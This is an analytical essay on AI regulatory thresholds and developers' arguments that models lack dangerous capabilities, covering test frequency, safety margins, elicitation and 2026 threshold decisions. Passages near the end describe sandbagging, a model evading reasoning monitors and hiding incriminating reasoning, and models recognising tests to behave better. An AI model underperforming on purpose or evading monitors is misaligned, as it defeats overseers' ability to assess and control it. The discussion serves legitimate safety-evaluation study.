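Testing capabilities directly would avoid most of the errors that come from using compute as a proxy, but developers can't test a model before it exists. The Transformer article also argues that testing every new model would require thousands of evaluations, which only the largest companies could manage. As a compromise, some versions of SB 1047 also covered any model with capabilities similar to models above the compute threshold. This would have covered a model like R1. But the provision depends on someone noticing the similarity, and a developer that wants to avoid the rule has a reason not to check carefully.

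Effective compute would account for algorithmic improvements, and Heim and Koessler consider it a better guide to risk than raw compute, but it is much harder to measure. Estimates of algorithmic progress differ so widely that two honest developers could calculate very different figures for the same model.

The number of users is another possible criterion. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, also written for the Commission, proposes counting the people who interact directly with a model. This suits harms that grow with use, such as bias, whether or not the model is at the frontier. It is a poor guide to pathogen risk, because one user may be enough to cause harm. Nobody can count the users before release, either.

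A law can instead apply to developers, as California's and New York's partly do by using revenue as a criterion. If such a law covered everything a large developer released, differences in compute between its models wouldn't matter, and a case like GPT-5's would cause no difficulty. Revenue is also easy to check. But the law wouldn't cover a small company that used a very efficient training method or distilled somebody else's model.

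Whichever trigger a law uses, it only determines who must examine a model more closely. In Europe, the rules for that examination are less settled than the threshold. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked standards bodies to write standards for general-purpose models and was referring developers to the Code of Practice. The pathogen developer would know to the week when it had to notify the Commission, but would have no official standard for how good its virology tests had to be.

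## Developers' claims that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous

Without an official standard, developers largely decide for themselves how often to test a model and how far below a danger threshold it has to score. Several have published their answers in safety policies. Anthropic used scaling relations for both decisions in its first policy but doesn't use them for either in its current one.

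### Testing after every fourfold increase

In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels. It put Claude 2 at level 2, for models with early signs of dangerous abilities but no real risk of catastrophe yet. It also promised to pause training if its models' abilities were about to exceed what its safeguards could handle. To notice this in time, it would test for level 3 abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the company's later changes. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests after every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed to test after every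 sixfold increase.

If effective compute grows 10- to 30-fold a year, it doubles in about two and a half to three and a half months, quadruples in five to seven, and grows sixfold in six to nine. Within a single training run, the last fourfold increase takes up the final three quarters, so a developer that tested its model a quarter of the way through could finish the run before the next test was due.

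Testing a model only after each fourfold increase in effective compute is safe only if the model is far enough from the dangerous level at each test. Anthropic originally set a sixfold buffer, so a model that passed should need at least six times its effective compute to reach that level. By the next test, a factor of 1.5 would remain to absorb errors. That is a small margin, because near Chinchilla's scale a 1% error in loss corresponds to roughly a factor of two in compute.

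To apply the buffer, a developer also has to know how steeply scores rise with compute. Suppose the danger line is a score of 50%. If a tenfold increase in compute raises the score from 12% to 50%, as in the made-up example of hinting, a model with a sixth of the compute needed to reach the line scores 17%. If the same increase raises the score only from 27% to 50%, that model scores 31%. A model that scores 25% would therefore pass only on the second, shallower curve.

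Anthropic found that it couldn't measure the sixfold buffer. In October 2024, it admitted in its log of policy changes (Anthropic 2026) that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer. It could not make confident predictions with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, although a buffer is most useful when capabilities stop improving smoothly.

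The new version of the policy dropped the numerical buffer and kept the fourfold trigger. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model needed a full assessment if tests showed a gain equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no way to measure their effect. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold.

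Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. A multiple of compute no longer triggers a test. The capability criterion covers gains from any source, including those that a compute figure leaves out. Effective compute was also an unreliable basis for a trigger, since estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.6 to 60 times a year. But employees and auditors could check whether a model had reached a fixed multiple, whereas Anthropic itself decides what counts as significant.

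### The premises of an inability argument

Testing more often helps only if failing a test is good evidence that the model lacks the ability. Clymer and colleagues set out the standard argument that it is, which would have six premises in the pathogen case.

1. A red team has worked out how people could use the model to make a pathogen if nothing restricted them, as though the developer had published the weights.
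2. The team has designed proxy tasks such that a model that fails them can't carry out any of those plans.
3. The model fails the tasks even after fine-tuning on them, for example on demonstrations by human experts.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will keep failing for as long as it is in use, however it learns or people modify it.
6. The red team is about as good at finding dangerous plans as the users, or the model itself.

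The last premise is hard to defend because no red team will find the best possible scaffolding, the software that people build around a model. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer can either argue that better scaffolding won't make the model dangerous, or track improvements in scaffolding and reassess the model. The second option assumes that the developer can still withdraw the model, so it doesn't work once the weights are published.

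*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives a similar list. It comes from MIRI, the nonprofit behind the highest estimate of algorithmic progress. The paper identifies three assumptions behind claims about an existing model: the testers have considered all the relevant threats, the proxy tasks are valid, and elicitation was adequate. For a future model, developers watch for a precursor, an easier ability that should appear before the dangerous one. This requires four more assumptions: the precursor is necessary for the dangerous ability, enough compute separates the two, developers are tracking everything that raises capability, and their forecasts are accurate.

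A scaling relation can support only some of these assumptions.

| Assumption | What a scaling relation can contribute |
|---|---|
| Testers have considered every relevant threat | Nothing, since a curve covers only the abilities somebody chose to measure |
| A model that fails the proxy task will fail the dangerous one | Nothing |
| Testers got the model's best performance | A rough check, because a score far below the trend suggests that they didn't |
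| The precursor is necessary | Very little, since a curve can show which ability came first but not that one depends on the other |
| Enough compute separates precursor and danger | An estimate, if smaller models already show both abilities |
| The developer tracks everything that raises capability | Nothing, since the forecast depends on this being true |
| The forecast holds until the next test | Direct support, over a short distance and with a fixed recipe |

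The compute gap between the precursor ability and the dangerous one determines how often a developer has to test. Suppose the precursor appears at 10^25 FLOP and the dangerous ability at 3 × 10^25. A developer that tests at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and next after a fourfold increase to 3.6 × 10^25, finds neither ability in the first test and both in the second. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can yet predict how large such a gap will be, or even whether it will exist, because both abilities may depend on a third factor and appear together.

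Precursors also stop being useful for ruling out a dangerous capability once models have them. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could rule out its two thresholds for automated AI research by showing that a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. By February 2026, METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, though METR's tasks are not the same as Anthropic's. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. But it wrote that confidently ruling out this threshold was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

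Barnett and Thiergart are more optimistic about testing for misuse than about testing for harm that AI systems cause on their own. In testing for misuse, a developer can give its testers advantages that users don't have, such as fine-tuning and a version without safety training. But an autonomous system might find a dangerous route that no human considered, possibly one that doesn't require the skills tested by the proxy tasks.

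They want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, have outside experts review them, and stop development if the justification is inadequate. Publishing the assumptions would take little effort and show which parts of a safety argument are judgement. The demand to stop is far more contentious. By their own account, developers can't currently justify many of the assumptions, so a strict version of the rule could halt much of frontier development.

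### How large a safety margin has to be

Suppose a developer decides that a model scoring 50% on its virology test would be dangerous, and forecasts that its next model will score 35%. Its safety margin is 15 percentage points. Whether that is enough depends on how wrong such forecasts tend to be.

In the Stanford team's experiments with hinting, forecasts from ordinary curves had a median error of 21 points. A 15-point margin is far too small for such forecasts, because at least half of them missed by more than that. If the misses were evenly divided between too high and too low, at least a quarter of the models forecast to score 35% would score 56% or more. Hinting reduced the median error to 4.3 points, and a 15-point margin, about three and a half times that error, looks comfortable.

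But half the errors were larger than the median, and the median doesn't show how much larger. Nine forecasts with errors of 1, 2, 3, 4, 4.3, 6, 9, 25 and 40 points have a median error of 4.3, and two of those errors would exceed the margin. The chance of crossing the danger line depends on how common such large errors are. The table gives that chance for three standard distributions of errors, all centred on zero and with a median size of 4.3 points.

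| Distribution of errors | Chance that the model scores above 50% |
|---|---|
| Normal | 0.9% |
| Laplace (large errors more common) | 4.5% |
| Cauchy (very large errors fairly common) | 8.9% |

The developer would do better to set its margin by the worst underestimate in its record. If the next forecast is like the previous n, the chance that it will be a worse underestimate than any of them is at most 1 in n + 1. With nine past forecasts, this margin still has up to a 10% chance of being too small. Reducing that to 1% takes 99 forecasts, all of similar abilities and over similar distances. The published errors come from ordinary benchmarks, so they are only a rough guide to errors on a virology test.

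A margin in points can also disappear quickly as models improve. On the steeper of the two curves above, doubling the effective compute raises a score from 35% to 50%. A developer that waited for a fourfold increase before testing again would find that the score had risen to 64%.

The developer can avoid the forecasting error by testing the finished model, but it still needs a margin for any capabilities its testers failed to elicit.

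### Whether the testers got the model's best performance

In its October 2024 review, Anthropic also admitted that some of its tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, including best-of-N sampling (taking the best of several answers) and chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason in steps). Such omissions can be enough to erase a safety margin. If a model has a 35% chance of answering each question correctly, two independent attempts give it a 58% chance of at least one correct answer, which puts it over the 50% threshold for a user who can recognise the correct one.

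Anthropic described the risk of substantial under-elicitation as low. A member of its alignment stress-testing team was more precise in a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, saying that the under-elicitation had been significant but the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. This reasoning is sound as long as the margin is large, but near a threshold the same under-elicitation could reverse the conclusion.

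Some elicitation techniques improve a model's performance as much as a large increase in training compute would. Barnett and Thiergart cite *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which reviewed techniques such as tool use, better prompting and scaffolding. Most improved benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. A single technique could therefore improve performance more than the fourfold increase that used to trigger a new test at Anthropic.

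In 2023, Anthropic counted any ability that a model could reach with post-training that cost less than 1% of its training. For a 500-billion-parameter model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, 1% of the compute is 5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than 500 times the compute needed to fine-tune the model on 300 million tokens. Anthropic later replaced such figures with a general requirement to match the efforts it expects from adversaries. This requirement reflects the threat better, because an attacker's budget doesn't depend on the cost of the original training run, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

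Fine-tuning is the strongest of the usual methods. Clymer and colleagues treat a model's failure after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns from worked examples, as strong evidence of inability. That evidence covers only the strategies in the examples. Clymer and colleagues consider failure after reinforcement learning less informative.

A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in adversarial tests, where the company pushed Astra to evade monitors that read its written reasoning, the model could strategically underperform in evaluations without being detected. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show that Astra can hide underperformance, but not that it does so unprompted. Astra was also better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling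 what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information there.

A developer claiming that a model lacks a dangerous capability can't rely on reading the model's reasoning to confirm that it tried. A capability trend could provide a second check. If a series of smaller models scored 10%, 20% and 30% on a virology test, and a larger model trained by the same recipe scored 12%, the developer would have reason to suspect that something had suppressed the score. The check would fail if the smaller models were also deliberately underperforming. A developer that had filtered virology out of the larger model's training data would expect the drop anyway.

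A model may also behave better because it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did. OpenAI measures what it calls verbalized metagaming, in which a model writes, in its reasoning, about how it will be graded or monitored. The measure misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down. As models get better at controlling their written reasoning, a lower count could mean that they recognise fewer tests or that they mention them less often.

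Models' ability to recognize tests seems to increase with scale. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used probes on 15 models, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, to measure how well their activations distinguish tests from ordinary use. The distinction became clearer as model size increased, roughly following a power law. A probe can't show that a model uses this information, and the largest of these models is small by current standards. But if the trend continues, a developer that extends a capability curve to a larger model is extending it to a model whose test results are less trustworthy.

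Test recognition is a greater concern for claims about a model's behaviour than for claims about its capability. Recognising a virology test doesn't lower a model's score unless the model also holds back, and fine-tuning it on correct answers makes holding back harder. OpenAI accordingly lists test recognition as a limitation of its alignment results, which concern Astra's behaviour.

### The threshold decisions of 2026

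OpenAI took less than a month to reach its decision on Astra's hacking ability. Its policy defines a model's cyber capability as Critical if the model can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" this level, citing internal evaluations from the previous few days and the views of experts. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold, and *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) concluded that Astra did meet it.

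Serious doubt was enough to justify the first statement, which withdrew a claim that a model lacked an ability. The last statement claimed that a model had one, which requires a demonstration, and OpenAI had several. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer, and it gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

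OpenAI got this evidence by testing a model it had already trained, so none of it involved extrapolating from compute. Its conclusion still requires some inference, because it describes Astra in terms of the first definition, as able to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems, but the published examples of successful attacks come from only a few. Still, a few working attacks on systems of this kind are strong evidence that a model is dangerous, and sandbagging could only have made the results look weaker.

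Testing found the ability late. On 7 August, OpenAI was still introducing stricter security controls, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet them. OpenAI mentions no forecast of the ability, though a reliable one could have let it put those controls in place before the model existed.

Anthropic's decisions on chemical and biological weapons include negative findings, which are harder to support. Its system cards use two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A CB-1 model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of weapon. A CB-2 model can replace the experts needed to develop new types, of whom there may be only hundreds in the world. In its July decision on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic chose to "treat the model as having" CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It also treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and used the same protections.

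"Treat as having" is a weaker claim than "meets", because a developer can apply safeguards to a model without proving that it needs them, as several did in 2025. The actual claim of inability is the finding that a model is below CB-2, and that finding has become less certain. When Anthropic decided in June that Claude Mythos 5 was below CB-2, it called the judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic had revised the threshold's definition two weeks earlier, so its findings from before then aren't strictly comparable with this one.

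For a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, the case that it was below CB-2 relied mostly on exercises in which experts and non-experts tried to get dangerous help from it. The model fell short on strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. These exercises tested the finished model directly, without relying on a scaling curve. But the case still depends on the elicitation premise, because it uses the participants' results to infer what a team with millions of dollars and more time could get from the model.

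Anthropic has also ruled out dangerous abilities by comparing models. It concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 was below the threshold for automated AI research because the model did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. If Mythos 5 is below the threshold, a model that is weaker on all the relevant tests very probably is too. This is safer than extrapolating because the new model falls within a range that Anthropic has already examined. But if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5, it could also be wrong about every model it cleared by this comparison.

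Only the threshold for automated AI research still depends on a trend. Under Anthropic's current policy, a model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress reaches double the expected rate and automation is a plausible cause. The expected rate is the fastest one sustained before AI contributed much to the research. To apply this second test, Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would have been without automation. Its example assumes that compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double that rate, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, equal to two years' growth at the expected rate.

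The threshold depends heavily on the assumed baseline rate of efficiency growth. If efficiency instead doubles each year, the threshold is 36-fold, and if it grows sixfold, the threshold is 324-fold. Both rates are within the range given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Anthropic acknowledged in July that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It also decided that constant or slowing progress would not count as crossing the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools.
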